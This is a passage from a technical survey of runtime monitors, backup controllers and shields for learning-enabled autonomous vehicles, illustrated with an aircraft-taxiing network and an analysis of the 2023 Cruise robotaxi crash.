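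The monitor also requires a value for the limit ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 500 runs under the new conditions, which isn't possible for an aircraft meeting them for the first time. They note that ε is often unknown in practice and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. Peper and colleagues' method for new environments instead accounts for this uncertainty by lowering the confidence in a fixed success rate.

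The guarantee still holds when the predictor is poor, but the margin is larger. Zhao and colleagues compared three types of network in a single experiment with 100 test runs. The bound was correct in 69, 78 and 87 runs, against a target of 70%. The shortfall of one run could be due to chance. The least accurate network reached 87 because its errors made its bounds very cautious.

A single bound on the whole formula doesn't show which part of the requirement might be violated, so Zhao and colleagues also compute separate bounds for each comparison at each future moment. In the comparison of the three networks, these detailed bounds were correct in every test run, so they were far more cautious than necessary. For a requirement that also covered communication between five drones, and excluding the time for the prediction itself, the single bound took about 0.05 seconds per run to compute, the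 faster of the two detailed versions took 0.09 seconds, and the slower one took 3.1 seconds.

### Separate intervals for different outcomes

A single robustness interval can also be uninformative when a system may behave in several very different ways. For example, an aircraft near the intersection might return smoothly or veer off, and an interval that covers both outcomes extends far to either side of zero.

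*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that computes a separate interval of robustness values for each kind of behaviour. The monitor uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic data, to generate many possible continuations from the current state. A second program sorts these into groups, such as left turns and right turns. For each group, the monitor finds the range containing the middle 90% of the robustness values and corrects it using real runs of the same kind.

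Their test of a requirement structured like formula (4) uses a signal that settles at one of three levels. The signal must reach at least 17.5 within 22 time steps and then stay there for 22 more, which only the highest level allows. A single interval was 23.2 units wide on average and ran from about −15 to 5, so it gave no useful verdict. The three separate intervals had a combined width of 10.8 and contained the true value in 90.5%, 90.4% and 89.9% of cases, against a target of 90%.

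Separating the groups helps only if their outcomes differ. In a crossroads test where every run kept a safe distance from another car, the separate intervals were 18% wider in total than the single one. Cairoli and colleagues write that their intervals always reach the intended coverage in each group, but they report coverage of 86.6% for one group at the crossroads and 86.2% for one in an obstacle course.

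Two of the four routes through the obstacle course were rare, and some of the intervals for those routes were infinitely wide. With a 10% error rate, the rule for p needs at least nine calibration runs in each group. Failed recoveries are also likely to be rare if a controller is good, so such a monitor has the least data on them.

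## What can a monitor observe in practice, and what takes over after an alarm?

In a simulator, a monitor can read the true cross-track error at any moment. On a real runway, TaxiNet supplies only an estimate of it, and the monitor is there because that estimate may be wrong. A monitor that uses the same estimate will share its errors. Suppose a shadow makes the network report 0.5 m while the aircraft drifts from 1 m to 5 m off the centreline. The monitor calculates a margin of 1.0 m at every sample and reports that the aircraft meets the requirement, although the aircraft ends up 3.5 m outside the tolerance.

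One of the TaxiNet networks described earlier misclassified about two thirds of the images taken from the left-hand range as coming from the middle range, and a monitor relying on it would report a recovery each time.

Subtracting an error margin helps only if the margin is small. Robustness is computed from minimums and maximums, so it can be off by as much as the largest error in any one sample. If the estimates may be wrong by 1.4 m, the monitor has to subtract 1.4 m from each robustness value. The highest possible robustness is 1.5 m, so the monitor could confirm a recovery only if the aircraft appeared to be within 0.1 m of the centreline.

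### Predicting failure from the conditions

Seshia and colleagues built a monitor for TaxiNet that uses conditions such as the weather and the time of day to predict whether the aircraft is about to stray, without estimating its position. They suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's output, because a monitor should use only trustworthy data.

Their requirement was that the aircraft come within 2.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the simulation. In words, this is formula (2) with a tolerance 1 m wider than Boeing's. They produced the monitor in four steps:

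1. They ran 500 simulations, with the starting positions, hours and weather of the earlier TaxiNet tests.
2. At each time step, they kept only data that an aircraft could reliably obtain during operation.
3. They labelled each step by what happened afterwards. They skipped the next 5 steps and looked at the 10 after those. The label was "safe" if the requirement was met at 8 or more of the 10.
4. A program learned a *decision tree* from the labelled data. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as "is it after 12 pm?", that ends in a verdict.

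The 5-step gap gives the backup time to act. The 8-out-of-10 rule makes the monitor ignore brief violations, so it no longer predicts the exact requirement. In the example run from the second section, with one step per second and a tolerance of 1.5 m, the label at second 0 depends on seconds 6 to 15. The aircraft is outside the tolerance only at second 12, so the label is "safe", but that one second makes formula (2) false.

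The data can also be contradictory, because two runs under the same recorded conditions may end differently. One can cautiously label all such cases as dangerous or average their robustness. The number of possible conditions would also have made it impractical to learn a monitor that reproduces every label exactly. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 amounts of rain, 8 starting positions and a yes-or-no entry for skid marks gives 6,144 combinations.

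The first monitor used only the starting position, the weather and the time of day. It raised most of its alarms between 12 pm and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. This fits the earlier finding that the aircraft's own shadow confused the network.

In many simulations with the first monitor, the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet (about 300 m) along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. None of the monitor's inputs changed when the aircraft reached the skid marks, so no amount of extra training data would have helped.

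The second monitor also received information about skid marks over the last 10 steps. After 10 steps on a marked stretch, it raised an alarm and switched to a simple program that imitated a human driver and steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended. Short patches didn't trigger an alarm, since the aircraft recovers from those by itself.

Seshia and colleagues show example runs with smaller deviations but don't report how often either monitor raised a false alarm or missed a failure. A real aircraft would also need a source for the skid-mark data. A runway map could supply it, but a second camera-based detector might fail on the same images as TaxiNet.

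### False alarms and missed ones

When Seshia and colleagues trained the decision trees, they weighted missed dangers and false alarms so that the monitors missed fewer dangerous situations but raised more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 20 training cases reach the same end point of a tree, and 3 of them led to a violation. If both errors count equally, the training program labels the end point "safe", which is wrong 3 times, rather than "alarm", which is wrong 17 times. If a missed danger counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error is 27 for "safe" and 17 for "alarm", so the label becomes "alarm". In general, if a missed danger counts w times as much as a false alarm, the label is "alarm" when the share of dangerous cases exceeds 1/(1 + w), which is 10% for w = 9.

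When danger is rare, false alarms can outnumber justified ones. If 1% of situations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of those but raises an alarm in 5% of the harmless ones, only about 16% of its alarms are justified. Seshia and colleagues warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms. Their approach therefore allows the monitor to miss some dangers.

A monitor of this kind is in effect a learned description of the system's operational design domain (ODD). Seshia and colleagues propose improving it with a program that repeatedly searches for situations the monitor misjudges, adds them to the training data and learns a new monitor. Some of them later developed this procedure into a method for learning a system's ODD and applied it to autonomous driving.

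### Measuring the position in other ways

A monitor can also calculate the position without the network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace with three monitors that do this:

- One adds up the velocity from GPS over time. This is the preferred monitor.
- One finds the centreline in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS-based position.
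- One adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. The system uses it when neither of the others is available.

The order reflects how quickly errors grow. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s, the calculated position is wrong by 1.5 m after 30 seconds, which is Boeing's entire tolerance. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² leads to a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 30² = 4.5 m in the same time. The camera-based monitor doesn't drift like this, but it needs a visible centreline, so the skid marks that caused TaxiNet's errors would probably make it fail too.

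A monitor can be less accurate than the network and still be useful. If its error is at most 2 m, it can warn of a runway edge 8 m from the centreline by raising an alarm when it measures a distance of 6 m. It can't confirm that the aircraft is within 1.5 m of the centreline, so it could enforce the hard outer limit D but not the recovery requirement.

The system chooses among three commands (normal, slow and halt) according to the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked now. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft at 25 knots that brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 41 m to stop. If it points 5° off the runway's direction, it moves 3.6 m sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs about 10 m and moves 0.9 m sideways. Slowing down also gives the network time to produce better estimates, so the aircraft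 doesn't have to stop on the runway as often.

Collins tested the system with two deliberately badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and had to taxi at 4 pm, and the other had learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstration runs show that the approach can work, but they don't measure how often it would fail.

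### Checking timed requirements from images

Two papers from 2026 base the monitor on images. In one, *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026), a network estimates quantities such as the distance to pedestrians from 64-by-64-pixel images. The monitor then calculates a lower bound on the robustness of a past-time formula, such as "the way ahead was clear at each of the last 4 steps", using conformal prediction to set the error margin.

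They compare two designs. A *rolling* monitor estimates the current quantities at each step, stores the estimates and evaluates the formula on them. A *semantic-basis* monitor directly estimates the robustness of each basic timed statement. The rolling design is easier to train, but its margin has to cover the worst error at any step in the window, so the margin grows with the window's length. The table shows this for a simulated robot crossing a path used by pedestrians. The way ahead was always clear, so an ideal monitor would have confirmed 100% of the steps.

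| Length of window | Rolling: margin | Rolling: confirmed | Semantic-basis: margin | Semantic-basis: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| 4 steps | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| 16 steps | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |

Hoxha and colleagues also tested both designs on 567 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, using bird's-eye images they drew from the data. The lower bound was correct in more than 90% of cases for every formula, as intended. But this guarantee covers all steps together, so a monitor can meet it and still miss many violations of a rule that is rarely broken. Traffic satisfied one safety rule at 96% of the steps, and the semantic-basis monitor wrongly confirmed it at 31.9% of the rest. Those errors made up only about 1.3% of all steps, well within the permitted 10%. The rolling monitor wrongly confirmed the rule at 10.4% of the unsafe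 steps.

A stricter calibration makes the bound hold at every moment of a scene with 90% confidence. With this calibration, neither monitor wrongly confirmed any step, but the semantic-basis monitor could confirm only 52% of steps for this rule, down from 85%. None of the tested formulas required the system to return and then stay. The rolling monitor could evaluate such a formula from its stored values, but the margin would have to cover the deadline and the holding time together.

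The other paper, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), compares images instead of using distances in metres. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar scenes get similar lists. A basic statement in the logic is that the current embedding lies within a threshold distance of the embedding of a reference image. In the paper's example, the reference images show a robot's gripper without an object in it. The distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409, so "always not holding the object" fails at the fourth step, when the gripper closes on the object.

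On recordings of real robots, this method matched the true labels 94.0% of the time on average and identified the correct order of events in four out of five recordings. A vision-language model that answered questions about the same images matched the labels 56.7% of the time, but it was a small model from 2024 and therefore a weak baseline.

Kapoor and colleagues can also set the threshold by conformal prediction, so that the monitor detects a chosen share of the real events. In a simulated driving task, this raised the share of goal arrivals detected from 83% to 93%, but the share of reported arrivals that were real fell from 87% to 79%. A looser threshold is cautious when the event is "the aircraft is outside the tolerance", because it causes extra alarms, but when the event is "the aircraft is back", it causes more false reports of a recovery, which is the more dangerous error. The guarantee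 also applies only to single statements, not to whole formulas, and the logic can't yet express a recovery deadline because its operators have no time limits.

### Switching to a backup controller

An alarm helps only if something acts on it. The usual arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, in which an advanced controller, here the learned one, normally operates the machine. A decision module, which contains the monitor, switches between this controller and a simpler backup that engineers have verified. For TaxiNet, Seshia and colleagues suggest a backup that stops the aircraft, asks a human to take over, or both.

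The right backup depends on the machine. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, 2019) applies the idea of a backup controller to a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and to a neural controller for an artificial pancreas. A rover can stop and wait, but a patient's blood sugar keeps changing whatever the controller does. Stopping can also be safe without meeting the recovery requirement, as when an aircraft stops 3 m from the centreline.

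Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, explain that letting the learned controller continue whenever its next state is safe can fail, because the backup may be unable to keep the system safe from that state. For example, a car heading for a wall at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If the decision module checks one second ahead, it switches to the backup when the wall is 20 m away, and the car hits it.

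The switch should instead depend on a *recoverable set*, a set of safe states that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. The learned controller may act only if its action would keep the machine in the set. Otherwise the backup acts. Either way the machine stays in the set, so if it starts there, it never becomes unsafe.

This rule can be more cautious than necessary, since the learned controller may be able to escape a situation that the backup can't. Miller and colleagues therefore train the switch by reinforcement learning. They reward it for using the learned controller and penalise unsafe states so heavily that no later reward can outweigh the penalty. If a safe way of switching exists, the switch that earns the most reward is safe.

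In simulations of vehicles following a leader, the trained switch never violated safety, while two methods that only looked ahead sometimes did. The trained switch also often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50%. But the proof applies to the best possible switch, which training only approximates, so a network trained this way would need checking before anyone could rely on it.

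### How early must the alarm come?

For a recovery requirement, the backup also has to finish before the deadline. Let s be the time, counted from when the aircraft leaves the tolerance, at which signs of trouble first appear in the data. The aircraft meets the deadline α if

s + detection delay + handover time + backup's recovery time ≤ α

The alarm comes at the end of the detection delay, so it must precede the deadline by at least the sum of the last two terms. The signs of trouble must appear earlier still, ahead of the deadline by at least the sum of all three.

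The slow run from earlier sections gives an example with invented delays. The deadline is 6 seconds, and the backup can move the aircraft sideways at 0.5 m/s. The signs appear at second 3, when the aircraft is 2.6 m from the centreline. The monitor takes a second to confirm them, and the handover takes another. The learned controller stays in charge during this time and brings the aircraft to 2.0 m by second 5. The backup needs one more second to reach 1.5 m, so the aircraft just meets the deadline:

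3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6

If a human needs two seconds to take over, the aircraft is still 1.7 m away at second 6 and misses it.

This calculation assumes that the learned controller keeps steering towards the centreline until the handover. If it steers away at 0.5 m/s for those two seconds, the aircraft is 3.6 m from the centreline at second 5. The backup then needs 4.2 seconds and finishes at 9.2 seconds. In this case, each second of delay makes the backup finish two seconds later, because it starts a second later and also has to reverse the extra movement away from the centreline.

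To be safe in the worst case, the alarm rule has to allow for this. With a total delay of τ seconds, recovery is certain from a distance of e metres at second k only if

e ≤ 1.5 + 0.5 × (6 − k) − τ

For τ = 2, the limit at second 0 is 2.5 m, but the slow run starts at 4 m. No monitor with this delay could guarantee the recovery, however accurate its measurements. The engineers would need a deadline of at least 9 seconds, a faster backup or a shorter delay. The second TaxiNet monitor's 10 steps on skid marks also count as detection delay, which is a reason to keep that window short.

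### Correcting a single action

A *shield* checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces it only if necessary. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) treats this as a game between the controller and its environment. The shield forbids an action exactly when the environment could afterwards force a violation, whatever the controller does. This leaves the controller as much freedom as the safety requirement allows.

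Whether an action is safe can depend on more than the current position. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car 1 m from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast. They extend shields to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which requires the shield to store a few earlier positions. A shield for a recovery requirement would similarly have to track how long ago the aircraft left the tolerance.

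In the slow run, the aircraft stays within the limits calculated in the previous section, within which recovery is possible, until second 5. The learned controller's next action would take the aircraft to 1.7 m, so the shield replaces that action with the hardest permitted turn, and the aircraft reaches 1.5 m on time. The shield changes only one action in six, and there is no handover.

This works only if the shield receives an accurate position measurement. If the measurement may be off by 0.4 m, every limit has to be 0.4 m tighter, and the shield has to correct three actions in a row, starting at second 3. If the shield relied on TaxiNet's own estimate, it would let harmful actions pass when a shadow made that estimate wrong.

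### Handing control back

The alarm may stop as soon as the aircraft is back within the tolerance, but the cause may remain. Suppose the backup brings the aircraft back at second 6 and immediately returns control to the learned controller, which steers it out again at second 8 because of the same shadow. With a holding time of 4 seconds, the recovery has failed, because the aircraft stayed within the tolerance for only 2 seconds. The backup should therefore keep control at least until the holding time is over.

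Checking whether the cause of the alarm has gone also helps. The second TaxiNet monitor returned control once the aircraft had passed the skid marks. In Cofer's system, another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. If they do, the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after a temporary command to slow or halt. But some causes last for hours. On a clear afternoon, the first TaxiNet monitor would have left a human in charge most of the time.

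### From taxiing to collision avoidance

An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so a backup for collision avoidance has to manoeuvre. Cofer's design supplements the network with a baseline avoidance function, a monitor, and a manager that handles any intervention.

Cofer (2023) describes using Marabou, a program that checks statements about neural networks, to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned its own aircraft away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, but not always when the other aircraft was oncoming and already at the minimum distance. A monitor that raised an alarm only after this mistake would leave the backup very little time, so the shrinking distance would have to trigger the alarm instead.

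Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* describes a flight demonstration in which runtime assurance protected a neural collision-avoidance system against unintended behaviour. Such a flight can show that the monitor and the switch work together on a real aircraft, but by the 3/n rule, showing that failures are rare takes a long series of encounters without a failure.

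## What can be required in situations the designers did not foresee?

In an unforeseen situation, the requirement may still be right while the tests and proofs behind it no longer apply, or the requirement itself may be wrong. Better evidence that an aircraft meets the requirement solves only the first problem, because the aircraft could still be following a bad rule.

### When the evidence no longer applies

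A recovery formula specifies where the aircraft must be and by when, but not what pushed it out of place. It therefore applies to a gust, a burst tyre or a patch of spilt fuel, whether or not anyone foresaw them. A requirement tied to a particular cause is narrower. The fuel-controller benchmark described earlier requires recovery only after a sudden throttle change, so a leak that upsets the mixture doesn't trigger the requirement.

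The evidence does depend on causes. A success rate describes situations like the ones in the tests, and a proof depends on its assumptions. For the simple aircraft in the section on proofs, engineers could guarantee a return from 4 m within 3 seconds if the position estimate was never wrong by more than 0.5 m. They have proved a statement of the form

□(estimation error ≤ 0.5) → R

where R means "the aircraft returns within 3 seconds and stays". Suppose the runway lights reflect off standing water, the estimate is wrong by 3 m and the aircraft rolls onto the grass. The proved statement is still true, because its condition is false.

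| Assumption true? | Aircraft recovers? | "If assumption, then recovery" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | The guarantee applied |
| Yes | No | False | The model or the proof contains a mistake |
| No | Yes | True | The aircraft recovered without a guarantee |
| No | No | True | The aircraft failed, and the guarantee didn't cover it |

A monitor that checks only the combined statement reports success in the last row. It has to check the assumption and the recovery separately.

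The same gap affects agreements between road users. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys several such schemes. One guarantees that there are no collisions if all road users keep to a set of contracts. If a single driver breaks the contract, the guarantee ends for everyone nearby, but the other cars still have to act.

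Engineers can prove guarantees for several deadlines, so that a longer deadline may still be guaranteed when a shorter one is not. For the simple aircraft, they could add a guarantee with the 4-second deadline, which allows an error of up to 1 m. If the error turns out to be 0.8 m, the 3-second guarantee no longer applies, but the 4-second one still does.

### A truck on the centreline

Suppose the requirement itself is wrong. A gust has pushed the aircraft 4 m off the centreline, and a maintenance truck has stopped on the line 10 m ahead, where the aircraft's wing could hit it. The aircraft rolls at 5 m/s and can move sideways at 0.5 m/s, so it can move 0.1 m sideways for every metre it rolls forward. It needs 25 m of runway to get back within 1.5 m of the centreline.

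The sensible action is to straighten up and brake. At 2 m/s² the aircraft stops after about 6 m, short of the truck. But it is still 4 m from the centreline when the 6-second deadline passes, so it violates the recovery requirement. A shield that enforced this requirement would steer the aircraft towards the truck.

Measured by robustness, hitting the truck is a milder failure than stopping, even though stopping is the better choice, because formulas (4) and (5) contain no term for the truck. If the aircraft stops 4 m from the centreline, its robustness is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 m. If it keeps turning towards the line, it hits the truck after 2 seconds and comes to rest 3 m from the centreline, with a robustness of 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 m.

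Engineers could add an exception so that the aircraft has to return only if the way back is clear. But while the truck is in the way, the aircraft would satisfy the amended formula whatever it did, even if it hit the truck. Engineers would therefore also have to specify what the aircraft must do when its path is blocked, such as "stop". This exception covers only blocked paths, so they would still have to think of any others that are needed.

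### The Cruise crash

A real case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) commissioned an investigation and filed the results with a California regulator. They consist of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which gives these times:

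| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; only a brake command at this moment could still prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again and drags her about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h |
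| 5.8 | A mismatch in the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi's software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit and on which side. The pedestrian was too close to the front of the car for the lidar (laser distance sensors) to detect most of her, so the software placed her at the side. It therefore began an "outermost lane stop" instead of the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact.

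This manoeuvre was meant to take the car to a *minimal risk condition* away from active traffic, not back to its route. It was in effect a recovery requirement with a different target, a standstill at the edge of the road. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was labelled wrongly on its map, so the software didn't accept the place where it had stopped.

Exponent names the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause of the second movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. On this account, the rules were sound but received wrong inputs. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, faults the rules themselves. He calls it a poor approach to safety for a car to decide on its own to move after hitting an unidentified object that might be a person.

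Koopman's reading seems stronger. When the software chose its response, it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the rules allowed the car to drive off after a side collision with a possible pedestrian. The software can also be expected to make mistakes about where that person is just after a collision. Exponent itself writes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light, and parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out.

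A suitable rule wouldn't have had to describe the chain of events, which some Cruise staff regarded as too strange to plan for (one phrase Koopman quotes is "insane hypothetical"). Like a recovery formula, the rule "After hitting something, don't move until you know where everyone is" covers causes that nobody listed, so it doesn't need to mention a Nissan or a pedestrian thrown from another lane.

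### Stopping outside the known conditions

A cautious answer is to narrow the operational design domain and stop the machine whenever it leaves that domain. This works for conditions that change slowly and that instruments can measure, such as rain or darkness. For example, operators can keep an aircraft on the ground at night if it has passed its tests only in daylight.

A limit on permitted streets and weather wouldn't exclude the events of the Cruise crash. The taxi was driving below the speed limit on an ordinary city street, and Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed. According to Koopman, the reports don't mention environmental factors as a cause either. The unusual element was a three-second sequence of events.

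For fully autonomous driving, most of the verification methods in the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues repeat the reachability calculation during the drive, starting from the car's current situation, instead of relying on a fixed list of scenarios. They check the car's plan against the places other road users could reach. This covers situations that nobody tested, but it still requires assumptions about how other road users can move.

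Those assumptions can be too narrow. The taxi's software compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with its own planned path. It didn't check whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian, although their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. If engineers instead allow for any pedestrian near traffic being thrown in any direction, the car can hardly pass a pedestrian.

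### Adapting the monitor to unfamiliar inputs

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that a controller can cope with inputs that differ from its training data, so such a difference is the wrong test for raising an alarm. Many monitors use this test. The researchers trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting runs were very unlike the training runs, yet the pole stayed up with a good margin, so an alarm for every unfamiliar input would often have been false.

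Their own monitor predicts the robustness of the next few steps and subtracts an error margin, like the predictive monitors described earlier. The difference is that the margin keeps changing during operation. The monitor sets it from an error rate δₜ, and a smaller δₜ gives a wider margin. After each step it applies the rule

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the error rate the engineers want, γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts, and eₜ is 1 if the latest margin was too small and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A margin that is too small lowers δₜ by 0.0045, and one that is large enough raises it by 0.0005. Nine margins that are large enough therefore offset one that is too small, which pushes the long-run error rate towards 10% under any conditions.

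The long run is the weak point for a recovery requirement. With these settings, the share of steps with too small a margin is at most

0.1 + 21/T

in a run of T steps. For 2,100 steps the limit is 11%, and for 200 steps it is 20.5%. For 23 steps or fewer it exceeds 100%, so every margin in a 6-sample recovery could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The monitor also learns whether a margin was large enough only after the predicted period has passed. For a requirement with a 6-second deadline and a 4-second holding time, that can take 10 seconds.

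Wider margins cause more false alarms. To limit these, the monitor stores the stretches it predicted badly, sorts them into groups and trains a new predictor for each group. It keeps the old predictors and uses whichever one fits the current situation.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-tenth-scale car that steers through hallways using 21 lidar rays. They removed five rays or added random noise of up to 1.0 to the measurements. Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were justified. Warning time is measured in steps, up to a maximum of five.

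| Condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rays missing | Fixed margin | 0.56 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive margin and new predictors | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Noise | Fixed margin | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.5 |
| | Adaptive margin | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| | Adaptive margin and new predictors | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.9 |

With five rays lost, the adaptive margin alone still missed 44% of the violations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new predictors, which need training data from the new condition. The researchers collected 200 runs for each altered condition, and the extra training took up to 4,000 passes through the data. Because this data must be collected after the condition appears, the new predictors can help later cars but not the first car to lose five rays.

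Zhao and colleagues' fixed allowance for changed conditions was unusable here. The estimated change exceeded 10% in every altered condition, so no finite margin could give a 90% guarantee.

Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the car's own state and the positions of all obstacles, and that the requirement stays the same. The Cruise software was wrong about its map and about the person it had hit. Such a monitor can keep the evidence for a requirement up to date, but it cannot detect that the requirement itself is unsuitable.

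### Working out what the system depends on

Seshia and colleagues observe that engineers usually know what an autonomous system must achieve, but not under what conditions it will succeed. For example, a network that reads speed signs may do well on labelled photographs but fail in some weather or at some driving speeds, and examining the photographs doesn't reveal this.

Seshia has also proposed *introspective environment modelling*, which starts with the system rather than with the usual list of possible environments. An algorithm analyses the system and derives assumptions under which the system is sure to meet its requirement. It may use only assumptions that the system can check with its own sensors.

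The aircraft needs 25 m of runway to return, so one necessary assumption is that nothing occupies the strip it would sweep on the way. This assumption is useful because it follows from the aircraft's geometry and steering, and so applies to any object, whether a truck, a deer or a fallen sign.

A check of this kind worked in the Cruise crash. The software was no longer tracking the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but it still detected that something occupied the space ahead and braked for it. Koopman counts this among the things that went right.

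Some necessary assumptions can't be checked directly. Before the taxi moved again, the relevant assumption was that nobody was under it, but its lidar couldn't detect anyone there. Seshia and colleagues describe filters that estimate such hidden facts from a series of other readings. The taxi had some suitable readings: a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and one wheel was spinning against her resistance. But the software treated the wheel's behaviour as a fault in the car. Designers can build a filter only for a hidden fact they have already thought of, so filters don't cover situations they did not foresee.

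An algorithm might also find no usable assumption. If the aircraft can recover only when the network's estimate is accurate, and no independent sensor can measure the estimate's error, the system has no way to check whether it can recover.

### Letting lesser requirements yield

The obvious solution to the truck example is to rank the requirements. Avoiding a collision comes first, staying on the pavement second and returning to the centreline third. The aircraft should then stop at 4 m, which breaks only the third requirement, rather than turn towards the truck, which breaks the first.

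Mehdipour and colleagues describe a general form of this idea, the *rulebook*, proposed by Censi and others. A rulebook ranks rules by priority, though some pairs may be equal or unranked, and uses that ranking to order possible trajectories. A car might rank its distance from pedestrians above staying in its lane, and staying in its lane above the speed limit. A later method uses such a ranking to judge recorded drives. A drive fails if the car had an alternative that would have broken only less important rules.

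The taxi's second movement clearly fails this test, because staying put would have broken no rule more important than the one against blocking the road. But this judgment relies on hindsight. The software had inferred that the car had been hit from the side and that the lane continued to its right. Given those inferences, a ranking that put people first could still have allowed the car to pull over, because the software detected no conflict between the two rules.

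A strict ranking also works badly with small probabilities. If any chance of a person being under the car outranks any amount of blocked traffic, the car never moves again, because that chance is never exactly zero. The engineers have to choose a probability below which the car may follow the lower-ranked rule, and to choose it they must again weigh one harm against another.

A true-or-false rule can also stop being useful for ranking actions once it has been broken. After the taxi hit the pedestrian, "never hit a pedestrian" was false for the rest of the run, so the rule could not distinguish between standing still and dragging her. The ranking has to compare how badly each action breaks a rule, or include separate rules for the time after a collision.

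There is little agreement on how to rank the rules. The survey reports no consensus on how, or how far, automated cars should follow ranked rules, and only a few of its papers deal with priorities. Some researchers instead learn the priorities from people's judgements. One group compared a rulebook with several machine-learning models on 92 traffic scenarios that members of the public had judged. Such judgements can settle the ranking for familiar conflicts, but people can't be asked about a situation nobody has foreseen.

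### Requiring a safe stop instead of a return

If returning to the path may be wrong, engineers can require the machine to reach a minimal risk condition instead. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, an industry document, defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and the document says that safety is outside its scope.

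What counts as a suitable stop also varies. In the scheme Cruise used for technical faults, a car with reduced performance pulls over to the side of the road. A car that has lost part of its main driving system slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. One that has lost all of it stops quickly in its lane. The scheme ranks faults by how well the car can still drive, so the choice of stop depends more on the state of the car than on the people around it.

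In temporal logic, the requirement to reach such a state looks much like formula (2):

□(trigger → ◇[0,α] □ safe stop)

Only the target has changed, from "near the centreline" to "stopped in a safe place". Someone still has to define that place in advance, and the machine has to recognise it and reach it without causing harm. The Cruise taxi failed at both. An aircraft stopped on an active runway is also stable, but it blocks the next landing.

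Koopman proposes a condition on the movement itself. After a collision, the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. With the "release" operator from the driving rules, this can be written as

□(stopped after a collision → (cleared R stationary))

The requirement deliberately has no deadline. The car must remain stationary until someone or something clears it to move, even if that never happens.

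Waiting would have caused little delay here. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the taxi within 5 seconds of the impact, about 3 seconds after it had first stopped. By then the taxi was already pulling over. The assistants had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet, so they had a good reason to keep the car still. Human clearance can still be wrong, however. The remote assistants' description of the crash led Cruise to classify it at first as a minor collision.

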